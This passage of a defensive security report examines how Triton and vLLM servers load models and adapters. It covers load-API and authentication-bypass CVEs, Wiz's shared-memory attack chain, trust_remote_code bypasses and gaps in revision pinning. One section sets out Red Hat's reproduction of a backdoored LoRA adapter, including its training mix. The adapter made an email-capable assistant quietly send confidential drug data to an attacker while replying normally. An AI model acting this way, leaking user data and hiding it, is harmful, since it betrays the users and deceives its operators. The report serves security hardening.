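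ogvalt's report has a further implication for monitoring. After the load, ogvalt asked the server for its repository index, the list an operator would naturally consult to see which models are present, and got back an empty list. The developers labelled the report as a request for an enhancement, and later versions may behave differently. On version 2.42.0, at least, a model that arrived inside a request could run without appearing in the index. An operator who wants to know what callers have loaded should also keep the server's logs.

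### Requiring a secret for load requests

Operators who need `explicit` mode can limit who sends load requests. The option `--http-restricted-api` requires a shared secret for chosen groups of HTTP endpoints, and `--grpc-restricted-protocol` does the same for gRPC. Loading and unloading belong to the `model-repository` group. The other eight groups are `health`, `metadata`, `inference`, `shared-memory`, `model-config`, `statistics`, `trace` and `logging`. NVIDIA's *Inference Protocols and APIs* still marks the feature as beta.

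The operator writes the groups, a key and a value in a single option:

`--http-restricted-api=model-repository,model-config:<key>=<value>`

The key is the name of a request header, and the value is what that header must contain. For gRPC, Triton adds the prefix `triton-grpc-protocol-` to the key. Operators can repeat the option to protect different groups with different secrets, but each group can have only one secret. Everyone who loads models on a server therefore shares one credential for each protocol. To remove one person's access, the operator has to change the secret for everyone, and the operator can't tell from the secret alone who made a request. Unlike TorchServe's management keys, which expire, Triton's secret is set in the launch command and stays valid as long as the server runs with it.

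Triton enables HTTP and gRPC by default, and each restriction option covers only one of them. An operator who restricts only HTTP leaves the load function open on the gRPC port. TorchServe had a similar gap. Its developers corrected the management API's HTTP address in 2023, after ShellTorch, but did not correct the gRPC address until 2024.

NVIDIA's example sets both options and protects `shared-memory`, `model-config`, `model-repository`, `statistics` and `trace`, but not `logging`. *Preauth RCE on NVIDIA Triton Server* describes how callers could once use the log settings to write files anywhere on the server and so run code (CVE-2024-0087). Anyone who copies the example should therefore add `logging` to the protected groups.

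If the connection is unencrypted, anyone who can observe the network traffic can also read a shared secret and reuse it. Triton can encrypt gRPC traffic, but NVIDIA leaves encryption off by default and expects it to come from a gateway or proxy. The manual lists no encryption setting for HTTP.

### The Vertex AI gap

Triton has a separate endpoint that accepts requests in the format of Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for machine learning, and redirects them to Triton's ordinary functions. According to NVIDIA, `--http-restricted-api` also applies to these redirected requests, unless Triton was built without `TRITON_ENABLE_HTTP`, the compile-time option that includes the normal HTTP server. In that case, Vertex AI requests use unrestricted settings and need no secret.

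NVIDIA's ready-made containers include all features, so the gap affects people who compile their own server. Some do so for security. NVIDIA's deployment guide suggests leaving out unneeded features at compile time, and an operator who follows this advice by removing HTTP but keeping Vertex AI loses the restriction.

Triton also enables the Vertex AI endpoint by default when the environment variable `AIP_MODE` is set to `PREDICTION`. A custom image moved to Google's platform could therefore start accepting these requests with no change to its launch command. Anyone who does not use the service can set `--allow-vertex-ai=false` to keep the endpoint off.

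A 2024 copy of the deployment guide on GitHub describes the HTTP restriction but does not mention Vertex AI, so NVIDIA added the note about Vertex AI later. The note does not cover Amazon's SageMaker, for which Triton has a separate endpoint. Operators who enable the SageMaker endpoint should test whether their secret applies to it.

In `none` mode, the gap does not expose model loading, because Triton refuses all load requests, with or without a secret. The gap could still expose other functions that the operator meant to protect.

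### Flaws in the load API

GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database, lists CVE-2023-31036, a path traversal flaw in Triton's load API that could allow code execution. The flaw affected all versions before 2.40, which was released around November 2023, judging by Triton's monthly release schedule. According to NVIDIA's description, reproduced in NVD's *CVE-2023-31036 Detail*, the flaw affects only servers launched with the "non-default" `explicit` option. Running the server in `none` or `poll` mode would have prevented it.

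The second flaw, CVE-2025-23316, was in the way the Python backend used the name of a model. It inserted text from a load request into a system command without checking it properly, so a crafted name could add commands of the attacker's own. GCVE (2025) gives a score of 9.8 out of 10 and lists every version before 25.08 as affected. (NVIDIA's newer advisories use the container's number, which gives the year and month, in place of the server's version number.)

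The `none` mode would have prevented this attack as well. This time the official description did not mention the control mode, so a reader could easily conclude that every Triton server with the Python backend was open to attack. *Critical AI Infrastructure Security Threat* reports a test by a pseudonymous developer, RS xxx, in which the first load request to a server with default settings failed with the message "load / unload is not allowed". The developer had to restart the server in `explicit` mode to reproduce the flaw. This is only one test, but it agrees with NVIDIA's manual.

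The score of 9.8 therefore describes a server in `explicit` mode with no restriction on callers. This is a sensible basis for a vendor's rating, because some operators do run Triton that way, but a team with hundreds of servers to patch would want to start with those that accept load requests. In September 2025, the day after NVIDIA published the flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. In June 2026, EPSS, a statistical model, estimated a 0.6% chance that somebody would exploit the flaw within the next 30 days.

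On an unrestricted server in `explicit` mode, either flaw probably added little to what a caller could already do, since anyone who can send a Python model can already run code. The flaws would have mattered more behind a gateway that let customers load approved models by name and rejected any request with files or a configuration attached, because a crafted name might have passed through the filter. Operators who build such a filter should make it accept only names from a fixed list.

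Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24147* describes a less severe flaw from 2026, a path traversal in which an attacker uploads a model configuration and may obtain information from the server or disrupt it. Its severity score is only 4.8, partly because the attack is hard to carry out. The published description does not specify a control mode. But the load API is the documented way to send a configuration, and the default mode, `none`, refuses load requests, so it would probably have prevented this attack too.

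### Authentication bypasses in 2026

Several other flaws from 2026 concern authentication. In May, NVIDIA disclosed eight Triton vulnerabilities, listed in Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server (May 2026)* (2026). Two of them let an attacker bypass authentication, and both affect Linux versions before 26.03. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) gives the first a severity score of 9.8 and lists code execution as a possible effect. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24206* (2026) gives the second a score of 7.3 and does not list code execution. A third followed in July, with a score of 6.5 and code execution as a possible effect, according to *CVE-2026-47481* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

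All three flaws are authentication bypasses through an alternate path or channel, which means the software checks credentials at one entrance but not at another that leads to the same function. NVIDIA has said little about the mechanism in these public entries. The control that failed may not have been the restricted-API secret, because Triton can also authenticate gRPC clients by certificate. The Vertex AI endpoint could be the unchecked entrance, since it would fit the description and NVIDIA's note about it appeared sometime after 2024, but this is a guess.

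If a bypass gave an attacker access to the load API, Triton would still have rejected the load request in `none` mode, but the mode would have made no difference if the bypass gave access to shared memory or the log settings. The risk is greater for an operator who relies on the secret to make `explicit` mode safe, because the secret may be the only thing preventing a stranger from using the load API. It seems wise to put a gateway or a network rule in front of the server as well, and NVIDIA designed Triton on the assumption that operators would do so.

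Version 26.03 fixed the May flaws but is no longer recent enough. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (September 2026) lists some new flaws that affect versions up to 26.03 and others that affect versions up to 26.06.

### An attack that loads no model

In August 2025 the cloud security company Wiz published a way to take over a Triton server without logging in. The attack combined three flaws, CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334, all reachable through the Python backend.

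The backend runs each Python model in a separate process and exchanges data with it through shared memory, a region of memory that several processes can open by name. The safety of this arrangement depends on outsiders not knowing the name. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes the attack in three steps:

1. The attacker sends a very large request, which causes an error. The error message that comes back contains the full name of the backend's private memory region.
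2. Triton has a public feature that lets clients place input and output data in shared memory, to avoid sending it over the network. The attacker uses it to register the private region. Triton accepts the name because it doesn't check whether the region belongs to a client or to the server itself.
3. The attacker sends prediction requests that use the region for their input or output, and can thereby read and change the backend's internal data. By corrupting that data, or by forging the messages that pass between the processes, the attacker could gain control of the server.

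Wiz withheld the details of the last step and wrote that the chain could "potentially" give full control.

None of the attack's steps loads, replaces or unloads a model. The attacker needs only prediction requests and the shared-memory API, and both work in every control mode. A server that used the Python backend was as exposed in `none` mode as in any other, even with a read-only repository and only approved models. Operators may not have known that their server used this backend, because several others depend on it internally.

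Restricting the API might have stopped the attack, although the control mode could not have. NVIDIA's example requires the administrator's secret for the `shared-memory` group, which should have stopped an outsider at the second step. Wiz recommends only updating to version 25.07, which NVIDIA released on 4 August 2025, less than three months after Wiz reported the chain. Updating is the better remedy, but restricting shared memory would cause little disruption, because it works only between programs on the same machine and most remote clients have no use for it.

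Other researchers also exploited these internal messages. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) reports a flaw from the Pwn2Own hacking contest that let a crafted message make Triton write past the end of a block of memory. Combined with other flaws, it let an attacker without credentials run code as root, the account with full privileges. Running Triton under `triton-server`, an ordinary account included in NVIDIA's container, would limit what such code could do, but the operator has to select that account with Docker's `--user` option.

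## What does vLLM's runtime LoRA switch cover?

vLLM's runtime LoRA switch is an environment variable, `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`, and it works only on a server that the operator has also started with `--enable-lora`. The flag lets vLLM apply adapters at all. With the flag alone, the server offers the adapters that the operator lists at startup with `--lora-modules`, and callers can't add others. Setting the variable to true then lets adapters change while the server runs, through two endpoints or through plugins.

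An operator with a fixed set of adapters therefore doesn't need the switch, although some platforms built on vLLM turn it on, as in the example deployment in AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading*. An audit should check for both the variable and the flag. If the variable is on but the flag is missing, the endpoints don't exist, but they will appear when someone adds the flag to serve one ordinary adapter.

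### The load and unload endpoints

A request to `/v1/load_lora_adapter` includes an adapter's name and path. vLLM reads the adapter from that path, and any caller can then use it by putting its name in the `model` field of a prediction request. A request to `/v1/unload_lora_adapter` removes an adapter by name or ID.

The caller chooses the adapter's path, and vLLM's manual describes no allowlist or required folder for it. Unlike Triton's load request, vLLM's documented request has no field for the adapter's files, so they must already be somewhere the server can read, possibly on the internet. In the manual's startup example, the operator gives a Hugging Face repository name instead of a path. If the load endpoint also accepts repository names, which seems likely, a caller could publish an adapter on Hugging Face and have the server download it. Blocking the server's outbound connections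 would prevent this.

vLLM does reject some adapters, such as those whose rank exceeds `--max-lora-rank`, but that limit exists to save memory. A malicious adapter of ordinary size would pass.

A caller can also make a good adapter unusable by declaring the wrong file layout. Mixture-of-experts models divide some of their layers into many specialised parts, and their adapters come in two file layouts. If an operator allows both with `--enable-mixed-moe-lora-format`, vLLM uses the layout the caller declares without checking the file. When the declaration is wrong, vLLM loads the weights into the wrong places without raising an error, and the adapter produces nonsense.

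Reinforcement learning relies on vLLM's `load_inplace` option to replace adapters in place. The option also helps an attacker, because applications that already use an adapter's name will send their next requests to the new adapter. Leaving the option out of vLLM would not remove the danger, because a caller could still unload the old adapter and load a different one under the same name, though a few requests would fail in between.

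A monitoring tool that compares only adapter names would miss such a replacement. The server's model list, at `/v1/models`, also gives each adapter's location in its `root` field, so a changed location is a better warning sign. The location would stay the same, however, if the attacker overwrote the existing files and then reloaded them.

### How the warning changed

vLLM's *Using LoRA adapters*, from the 2024 manual, had a one-line note that the feature was "risky as user may participate model adapter management". An operator could easily have read this as a description of the feature's purpose. The manual for vLLM 0.10.2 kept the note and only corrected its grammar.

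The current LoRA manual rules out production use outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. The security manual calls runtime adapter loading "not a secure operation" and tells operators to keep both endpoints away from end users. The two conditions for loading are still off by default, so the developers have changed their advice more than the control. Teams that enabled runtime loading under the old note may never have seen the new warning.

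The source code contains a stricter warning than any of these: "This should ONLY be used for local development!" Mike Hepburn of Red Hat quotes it in *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) from the point where vLLM checks the switch. Taken literally, the warning rules out the reinforcement learning setups that the manual gives instructions for. According to the 2024 manual, the server logs a warning whenever the switch is on, so it may be possible to tell from old logs which servers had it on.

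### Loading an adapter with an ordinary request

The switch also permits resolver plugins, which let an ordinary prediction request make vLLM load an adapter that the server doesn't yet have. vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* presents them as a way to avoid manual configuration and restarts. If several resolvers are active, vLLM loads the first matching adapter any of them finds. It uses that adapter to answer the request, and the adapter then stays available to every other caller.

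vLLM comes with two resolvers. The first, `lora_filesystem_resolver`, searches one local directory, which the operator sets in `VLLM_LORA_RESOLVER_CACHE_DIR`. A request for `foobar` makes it look for a subdirectory called `foobar`. The second, `lora_hf_hub_resolver`, downloads from the Hugging Face repositories listed in `VLLM_LORA_RESOLVER_HF_REPO_LIST`. The caller gives the repository and a folder inside it, and vLLM downloads that folder if it contains an `adapter_config.json` file. The manual calls these remote downloads insecure and unsuitable for production.

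To use either resolver, the operator names it in `VLLM_PLUGINS`. Leaving that variable empty may not disable the resolvers, because vLLM loads every plugin it discovers of most kinds unless the variable narrows the selection, and the resolvers probably belong to one of these kinds. Leaving the directory and the repository list unset is a safer way to keep them inactive, and turning off the runtime switch is safer still.

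The directory setting limits callers to adapters in that directory, so security depends on who can write to it. The setting does not separate customers, so if an operator keeps every customer's adapters in the same directory, any caller who guesses an adapter's name can load and use another customer's adapter.

The repository list is narrower than TorchServe's `allowed_urls` because it contains exact repository names instead of patterns, which can be miswritten. But it allows every folder in a listed repository, including abandoned experiments and anything the owner uploads later. Anyone with upload rights can add a malicious adapter, and the server will load it the first time a caller requests it by name.

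Operators can also write their own resolvers. The Amazon S3 example in vLLM's manual inserts the name from the request into both the storage path and the local path without checking it. Anyone who adapts this code should restrict names to a known list or at least reject slashes and "..".

Blocking `/v1/load_lora_adapter` at a proxy does not stop resolvers from loading adapters, because the request that triggers the load looks like any other prompt. An operator who reserves the endpoints for administrators, as advised, may therefore still have a server where any user can load adapters.

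### A backdoored adapter on vLLM 0.25.1

Red Hat's article, published in September 2026, reproduces an attack by the security company Origin. The target, a pharmaceutical laboratory's productivity assistant, could send emails and was built on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model with half a billion parameters. The adapter taught it to recognise confidential drug data, email the data to an outside address and then reply to the user normally without mentioning the email.

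The adapter was 35 MB in size and had a rank of 16, the same as the median in Kliukovkin's census, so nothing about its dimensions would look odd. Training took about six minutes on one consumer graphics card and used 270 examples:

| Type of example | Number | Behaviour taught |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential drug data | 130 | Email the data to the attacker, then reply normally |
| Public pharmacology question | 55 | Answer without using a tool |
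| Request to email a colleague | 45 | Send the email to the colleague |
| Notes and small talk | 40 | Behave normally |

The 140 harmless examples kept the assistant useful and taught it to send legitimate emails correctly. Because this adapter reacted to a topic, a defender would have no single phrase to search for, unlike with Lelle's poisoned security filter, which reacted to one fixed citation.

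Red Hat tried four prompts before and after loading the adapter through vLLM's endpoint. Two were controls, a request to email a colleague and a public question, and two contained confidential data. The base model leaked nothing. With the adapter loaded, the model still handled both controls properly but sent the data to the attacker's address for both confidential prompts. The email tool was a stand-in that wrote to a local file, and all the data was invented. Red Hat then unloaded the adapter, and the model list showed only the base model again.

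Four prompts are enough to show that the attack works, but they give little evidence of how often it would work. A larger test might find confidential text that the model fails to recognise, or harmless text that triggers it. Red Hat also tested only a very small model.

Red Hat describes the attack as three requests, to load the adapter, use it and unload it, with no lasting traces. But unloading an adapter doesn't delete its files, which had to be on a disk that the server could read, and the web server's log would normally record the requests. The attack would also be harder on a real server than in the test, where the prompts asked for the malicious adapter by name. On a real server, an adapter under a new name would receive no confidential data, because no application would be using it. An attacker would have to replace an adapter that people already use, with `load_inplace` or by unloading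 it first, and leave the replacement there long enough for somebody to send it something valuable.

### Is it code injection?

According to Red Hat, the switch turns a prediction server into an "arbitrary-code-injection interface for model behavior". The qualifier "for model behavior" matters because code injection normally means that an attacker's instructions run on the victim's machine with the privileges of the attacked program, as happened in ShellTorch, where TorchServe executed the Python in an attacker's archive.

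The adapter in Red Hat's test was in safetensors format and contained no code for vLLM to execute, so it could not read the server's environment variables or open a network connection. The data left because the application had given the model an email tool and executed the model's call to it. Without that tool, the same adapter could have made the model give users false or useless answers, but it could not have sent their data anywhere.

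The phrase is useful as a comparison but misleading as a description of the flaw. The difference affects what a team should do after an attack. An attacker may have used a malicious TorchServe archive to steal every credential on the machine, so the safest response is to rebuild the server and replace the credentials. If the attacker loaded a malicious adapter, the team should unload it, delete its files and check every tool call and answer the model produced while the adapter was loaded.

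If an application runs programs that the model writes, an adapter can determine what those programs do. vLLM has a demonstration tool, off by default, that runs the model's Python in a Docker container, which may be able to reach the internal network. Adapters in pickle-based formats and full models that come with their own Python files would need separate precautions.

### What the API key covers

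Once the switch is on, vLLM's own protection for the two adapter endpoints is its API key, which the operator sets with `--api-key` or `VLLM_API_KEY`. The key covers paths that begin with `/v1`, including both endpoints. In the current version, it also covers paths that begin with `/v2`, `/inference` and `/cohere`.

TorchServe has separate keys for predictions and management, but vLLM's manual describes no separate key for administrators. If an operator gives customers the key to send prompts, they can also load, replace and unload adapters. vLLM recommends using a reverse proxy (a server that filters requests before they reach vLLM) or network controls to restrict the adapter endpoints to administrators. vLLM serves predictions and adapter loading from the same port, so a firewall that filters only by port can't separate them, and the proxy has to check each request's path.

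The key also doesn't protect some prediction endpoints. One of them, `/invocations`, exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker and calls the same functions as the protected endpoints. On a server with a resolver plugin, someone without the key could therefore probably trigger an adapter load through `/invocations`.

### How callers could skip the key

The key check itself has had two flaws. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-59425* describes the earlier one, in versions before 0.11.0rc2. vLLM's comparison of the caller's key with the real one took slightly longer for each correct character. An attacker could work out the key one character at a time by timing many attempts. This would have been laborious over a real network, because delays vary by far more than the time one comparison takes.

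The second flaw, CVE-2026-48746, let a caller bypass the key check without guessing. Every web request contains a path, such as `/v1/models`, and a Host header, which normally holds the name of the site. According to GitHub's *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6* (2026), vLLM relied on Starlette, a Python web framework, to rebuild the full address from these two parts, then extracted the path from it. Neither Starlette nor the web server beneath it checked that the header contained only valid characters, so a caller could add one that shifted the boundary between host and path. The extracted path then no longer began with `/v1`, and vLLM skipped the key check. The router, which decides which function to run, used the original path and ran the protected function. This is the same kind of mistake as TorchServe's ".." flaw and the bypass of vLLM's media allowlist.

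Version 0.22.0 fixed the flaw, which had affected every release since 0.3.0. vLLM added the runtime LoRA switch after 0.3.0, so in every release before 0.22.0 that had the switch, a caller who could reach the server directly could load adapters without the key. Red Hat's September test used a version with the fix and didn't need the bypass.

The security firm X41 D-Sec found the flaw during an audit of vLLM organised by the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF). OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026) warns that operators should treat vLLM's model and runtime controls as exposed if the server has no proxy in front of it. Servers behind a standards-compliant web server such as nginx were not affected, because it rejects the malformed header. The underlying flaw in Starlette has a separate identifier, CVE-2026-48710, and a separate fix, in Starlette 1.0.1. Containers often include their own copy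 of Starlette, so updating the copy on the host machine may leave them vulnerable.

GitHub rates the vLLM flaw "critical", while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48746 vllm* (2026) rates it "high". GitHub's rating assumes serious harm to confidentiality and availability but none to integrity, meaning that an attacker could not alter anything. That is reasonable for a server that only answers prompts, but with the LoRA switch on, an attacker could replace an adapter and so change the answers other people receive. Rating the harm to integrity as high would raise GitHub's score from 9.1 to 9.8. A team that had to choose which servers to patch first should have started with those that had the switch on.

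### Routes that change the base model

The runtime switch controls only adapters, but vLLM has other endpoints that can change the base model's weights. Such a change affects every user of the server, including those who use an adapter, and it works without `--enable-lora` or the runtime switch.

The main endpoint is `/update_weights`. According to vLLM's *Weight Transfer*, a reinforcement learning program uses it by opening a connection, announcing an update, transferring the weights in one or more batches and then finishing the update. The API key does not protect any of these steps.

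vLLM's documents disagree about when the endpoint exists. The security manual lists it among the endpoints of any server that generates text, separately from those that require development mode, which an operator turns on with `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1`. *Weight Transfer* and a May 2026 blog post from vLLM (2026) both state that the HTTP endpoints for weight transfer require development mode. The source code of vLLM 0.16.0 settles the question for that version: the function that adds these endpoints stops immediately unless development mode is on. The security manual therefore seems to overstate the exposure of an ordinary server. An operator can check a particular server by requesting `/is_paused`, which changes nothing and, in 0.16.0, belongs to the same group of endpoints. If the server answers "not found", the group is absent.

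Even in development mode, an attacker needs more than one web request to install new weights. The operator must have configured a transfer method, and the weights travel through a separate channel, usually NVIDIA's NCCL library for communication between GPUs. The attacker would have to run a program that exchanges data with the server over that channel. vLLM documents the protocol so that training programs can use it without installing vLLM, which also makes it easier for an outsider to write such a program.

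If a call to `/update_weights` fails, the model is left partly reloaded, but the server's health check still reports success. Kubernetes or a load balancer that relies on this check would keep sending requests to the broken model.

Development mode also adds `/collective_rpc`, which lets a caller run internal engine methods by name, and it too needs no API key. vLLM labels this endpoint "extremely dangerous" and tells operators never to use development mode in production. The LoRA switch offers no dependable protection on such a server, because a caller can bypass it and act on the engine directly. A team that turns on development mode only to transfer weights also gets this endpoint, so training servers need an isolated network even if they hold nothing confidential.

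A newer route does not require development mode. Setting `--grpc-port` opens a second port, which in the current version of vLLM includes a Control service that can pause the engine, shut down a managed engine or, if the operator has configured transfers, start a weight update. The port has no authentication or encryption. It uses the same network address as the HTTP server, so a server listening on every interface exposes both. An earlier edition of vLLM's security manual described only text generation on this port, so an operator who opened it under that version should review the decision before upgrading.

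| Route | When it exists | Does the API key cover it? | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/v1/load_lora_adapter`, `/v1/unload_lora_adapter` | `--enable-lora` and the runtime switch are both on | Yes | Adapters |
| Prediction request with a resolver plugin | As above, with a resolver and its source configured | Yes on `/v1` paths, no on `/invocations` | Adds adapters |
| `/update_weights` | Development mode; transfers also need a configured method | No | Base model |
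| `/collective_rpc` | Development mode | No | Depends on the method called |
| gRPC Control service | `--grpc-port` is set; weight updates also need a configured method | No | Base model |

An endpoint plugin can add a route at any path, including one that replaces a built-in `/v1` endpoint, and can give callers access to the engine's internal methods even when development mode is off. vLLM loads such a plugin only if it is listed in `VLLM_PLUGINS`, so an operator who edits that variable to add a LoRA resolver should check what else is on the list.

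### Adapter loading in SGLang and Dynamo

SGLang, another language model server, gained runtime adapter loading in June 2025 through a code change proposed in *Support dynamic LoRA loading / unloading in engine/server API* (lifuhuang, 2025). *LoRA Serving*, a copy of its manual, presents the load and unload endpoints as an alternative to listing adapters at startup. Unlike vLLM, SGLang has a separate administrator key, `SGLANG_ADMIN_API_KEY`, for changes to the base model. Its list of administrator endpoints for reinforcement learning does not include the two LoRA endpoints, so operators should test which key those require. NVIDIA's Dynamo, which distributes requests across many vLLM or SGLang workers, puts adapter loading on a separate port. Two settings, `DYN_LORA_ENABLED` and `DYN_SYSTEM_ENABLED`, are both off by default, and NVIDIA tells operators to keep the port on a trusted administrative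 network. An ordinary firewall can then separate administrators from users, which vLLM's single port does not allow. The caller still chooses the adapter's source, which can be a local file, an S3 bucket or a Hugging Face repository, so anyone who reaches that port has much the same freedom as a caller of vLLM's load endpoint.

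## Do vLLM's limits on model code and revisions hold?

The runtime LoRA switch covers adapters, but vLLM also loads a base model at startup, and two settings limit that load. Leaving `trust_remote_code` off, as it is by default, should stop vLLM from running Python files that come with a model. Pinning a revision should make vLLM load one exact version of the model's files.

Neither limit held reliably. Based on the published advisories, every vLLM release before 0.18.0 had at least one way to bypass `trust_remote_code`, and revision pinning did not cover some files until 0.22.0.

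| Flaw | Affected versions | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | All before 0.11.1 | Someone loads a configuration the attacker wrote |
| CVE-2026-22807 | 0.10.1 until 0.14.0 | Control of the model repository or local model directory |
| CVE-2026-27893 | 0.10.1 until 0.18.0 | Someone loads a malicious model repository |
| CVE-2026-41523 | All before 0.22.0 | Someone loads a malicious model of a certain type, with Python in optimised mode |
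| CVE-2026-47155 | All before 0.22.0 | The ability to change a repository after the operator has reviewed it |

None of the five lets a stranger take over a server just by sending it requests. The attacker has to supply or change the model's files, for example by publishing an attractive model, taking over a publisher's account or writing to the directory that holds the model.

### How a model brings its own code

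When a model comes with its own Python code, the `auto_map` entry in its `config.json` file lists the class to load for each role, such as reading the configuration. The class can be in the same repository or a different one.

To load such a class, vLLM calls a function in Hugging Face's Transformers library that downloads and executes the Python file. In the vLLM flaws below, that function ran any code it was given, so vLLM had to check `trust_remote_code` before calling it.

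Most operators can leave the setting off, since few repositories contain custom code. But Siddiq and colleagues found sustained growth in new Hugging Face repositories with custom code from October 2022 to September 2025. On two smaller platforms, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, every repository they collected relied on custom code.

### Three bypasses of `trust_remote_code`

NVD's *CVE-2025-66448*, dated 1 December 2025, describes a flaw that let vLLM run a model's Python code without checking `trust_remote_code`. The flaw was in vLLM's configuration class for an NVIDIA model type that handles both images and text. The vision part of such a model has its own configuration, and the class read the `auto_map` entry there, fetched the Python file it referred to and ran it.

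OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) describes an attack that uses two repositories. The first looks harmless, but its `config.json` points to the second, which holds the malicious Python. A reviewer who searched the first repository for Python files would find none. The attacker could also keep a harmless script in the second until the review was over.

Operators who didn't use NVIDIA's model were probably at risk too, because an attacker could declare that model type in any repository's configuration. Reading the configuration was enough to trigger the flaw, so it also affected build jobs and developers' laptops that used vLLM's loading tools without serving a model.

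According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-66448*, the developers fixed the flaw by deleting the file containing the class. OSV lists every release back to 0.0.1 as affected but marks the version that introduced the flaw as unknown. The oldest releases probably predate the class.

CVE-2026-22807 was a broader version of the same mistake, and deleting one class did not fix it. When vLLM chose the class to run a model, it loaded the Python code named in every `auto_map` entry in the configuration, regardless of the setting. The attacker did not need a particular model type or a second repository. A team that upgraded to 0.11.1 in December to close the earlier flaw was still vulnerable to this one until it installed 0.14.0.

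OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) points out that the code ran before the server handled any requests, so an API key or a proxy in front of the server made no difference. The flaw also worked with a local directory, so an intruder with write access to it could run code at the next restart.

The two flaws have much the same effects but different severity scores, 7.1 and 8.8 out of 10. The lower score, for CVE-2025-66448, is based on the assumptions that the attack is difficult and the attacker already has some privileges. Neither assumption fits well with OSV's own account, in which the attack requires only two repositories and a victim who loads one of them. It seems safer to treat both flaws as equally serious.

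CVE-2026-27893 became public in March 2026. In the code for two models, the developers had hard-coded `trust_remote_code=True` in calls that loaded a component, overriding the operator's setting. These calls loaded the vision part of an NVIDIA Nemotron model and the image processor of Kimi-K2.5, which prepares pictures for the model. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) notes that both earlier fixes were in place but that these calls were on "different code paths".

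The developers probably wrote `True` because the components would not load without their own Python code. The advisory recommends passing on the operator's setting and raising a clear error when a component needs code that the operator has not allowed. This is the right behaviour, but the setting applies to the whole model, so an operator who turns it on for an image processor also permits any other Python code that comes with the model.

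The same flaw has a second CVE number, so anyone counting vLLM's flaws by CVE will count it twice. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) describes the same two files and calls the problem an incomplete fix for the two earlier flaws. It also classifies the flaw as path traversal, which does not match its own description.

### A check that Python removes

CVE-2026-41523 is a flaw in a different safeguard. Some models that classify or rank text finish with an activation function, which turns a raw output into, say, a score between 0 and 1. The model's `config.json` can name the function to use. vLLM was supposed to accept only names that begin with `torch.nn.modules.`, where PyTorch keeps such functions. It then imported the named object and called it.

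The developers wrote this check as an assertion, a Python statement that stops the program if a condition is false. Programmers mostly use assertions to catch their own mistakes during testing, so Python leaves them out in optimised mode, which an operator selects with the `-O` option or by setting `PYTHONOPTIMIZE=1`. In that mode, vLLM ran without the check and imported whatever the configuration specified.

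*vLLM*, a copy of the advisory from the security company Corgea, lists three conditions for an attack. Somebody must load the malicious model, Python must be in optimised mode, and the model must be a cross-encoder, a type that scores pairs of texts and is common in search systems. The advisory states that people run vLLM in optimised mode in production, but gives no figures.

The code quoted in the advisory shows a further obstacle for an attacker. vLLM could import only objects that Python could already find on the machine, and it called them without arguments. An attacker would therefore seem to need something harmful where Python could find it, and the advisory does not explain how they would get it there. "Arbitrary code execution" may still be accurate, but the attack looks harder than the three `trust_remote_code` bypasses, which downloaded the attacker's code.

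The phrase "any unauthenticated attacker" in NVD's description of the flaw means only that the attacker needs no account on the server. It does not imply an attack over the network. NVD also lists several Red Hat products as affected, including AI Inference Server and OpenShift AI, so the flaw extended to companies that had never installed vLLM themselves.

A Python login library, pysaml2, had the same kind of flaw in 2017, and two widely used code checkers, Bandit and Ruff, flag assertions because they can cause it. The advisory suggests using an ordinary `if` statement that raises an error instead, because Python keeps those in every mode. Operators who can't upgrade to 0.22.0 yet can avoid the flaw by removing any use of `-O` and `PYTHONOPTIMIZE` from their launch scripts and container images.

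### What a pinned revision missed

A Hugging Face repository keeps a history of its files, and each saved version, or commit, has its own identifier. Unless the operator chooses otherwise, vLLM downloads the latest version. With `--revision`, the operator can name a particular commit. A separate option, `--code-revision`, does the same for the model's Python, which may be in another repository where the first identifier means nothing. (Both options also accept the name of a branch or tag, but the repository's owner can move those to a different commit, so only a commit identifier is a real pin.)

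Teams pin a model so that they serve the files they reviewed and can return to them later. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* reproduces the advisory for CVE-2026-47155, which states the rule they rely on. Every file that vLLM loads as part of a model should come from the pinned version, unless vLLM offers a separate pin for that file. vLLM broke this rule in several places:

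- When a model's Python came from another repository, vLLM did not pass on `--code-revision`, so it could run a newer version of the code than the one the operator had chosen.
- When an operator named a single file in GGUF, a format for compressed models, vLLM ignored the pin for that file. In this case the unpinned file could be the model itself.
- BGE-M3, a model for search, has two extra sets of weights, and vLLM did not apply the pin to them.
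- vLLM loaded the image processor of Kimi-K2.5 without a pin.
- Kimi-Audio, which takes sound as input, contains a version of the speech model Whisper in a subfolder. vLLM loaded both the configuration and the weights in that subfolder without a pin.

vLLM's general loader applied the operator's revision only to the main weights of BGE-M3 and Kimi-Audio. For secondary weights, it used the location and revision declared in each model's code, which set `revision=None`, meaning the default version.

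In this example, which uses invented commit identifiers, a team reviews commit `a1` of the Kimi-Audio repository and starts a server with `--revision a1`. At that point `a1` is also the latest commit, so everything the server loads is what the team reviewed. A week later the publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's password, commits a change to the Whisper subfolder as `b2`. The next day traffic rises, and the team starts another server with the same command.

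| Component | Version reviewed | First server | Second server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main weights | `a1` | `a1` | `a1` |
| Whisper configuration | `a1` | `a1` | `b2` |
| Whisper weights | `a1` | `a1` | `b2` |

The two servers now have identical settings but may interpret the same recording differently. The first keeps the old Whisper weights in memory until it restarts, when it can load the new ones too. If the team notices strange answers and rolls back to an older commit, `z9`, it gets the main weights from `z9` but still gets Whisper from `b2`. The deployment records would also be wrong, because they would show `a1` for both servers.

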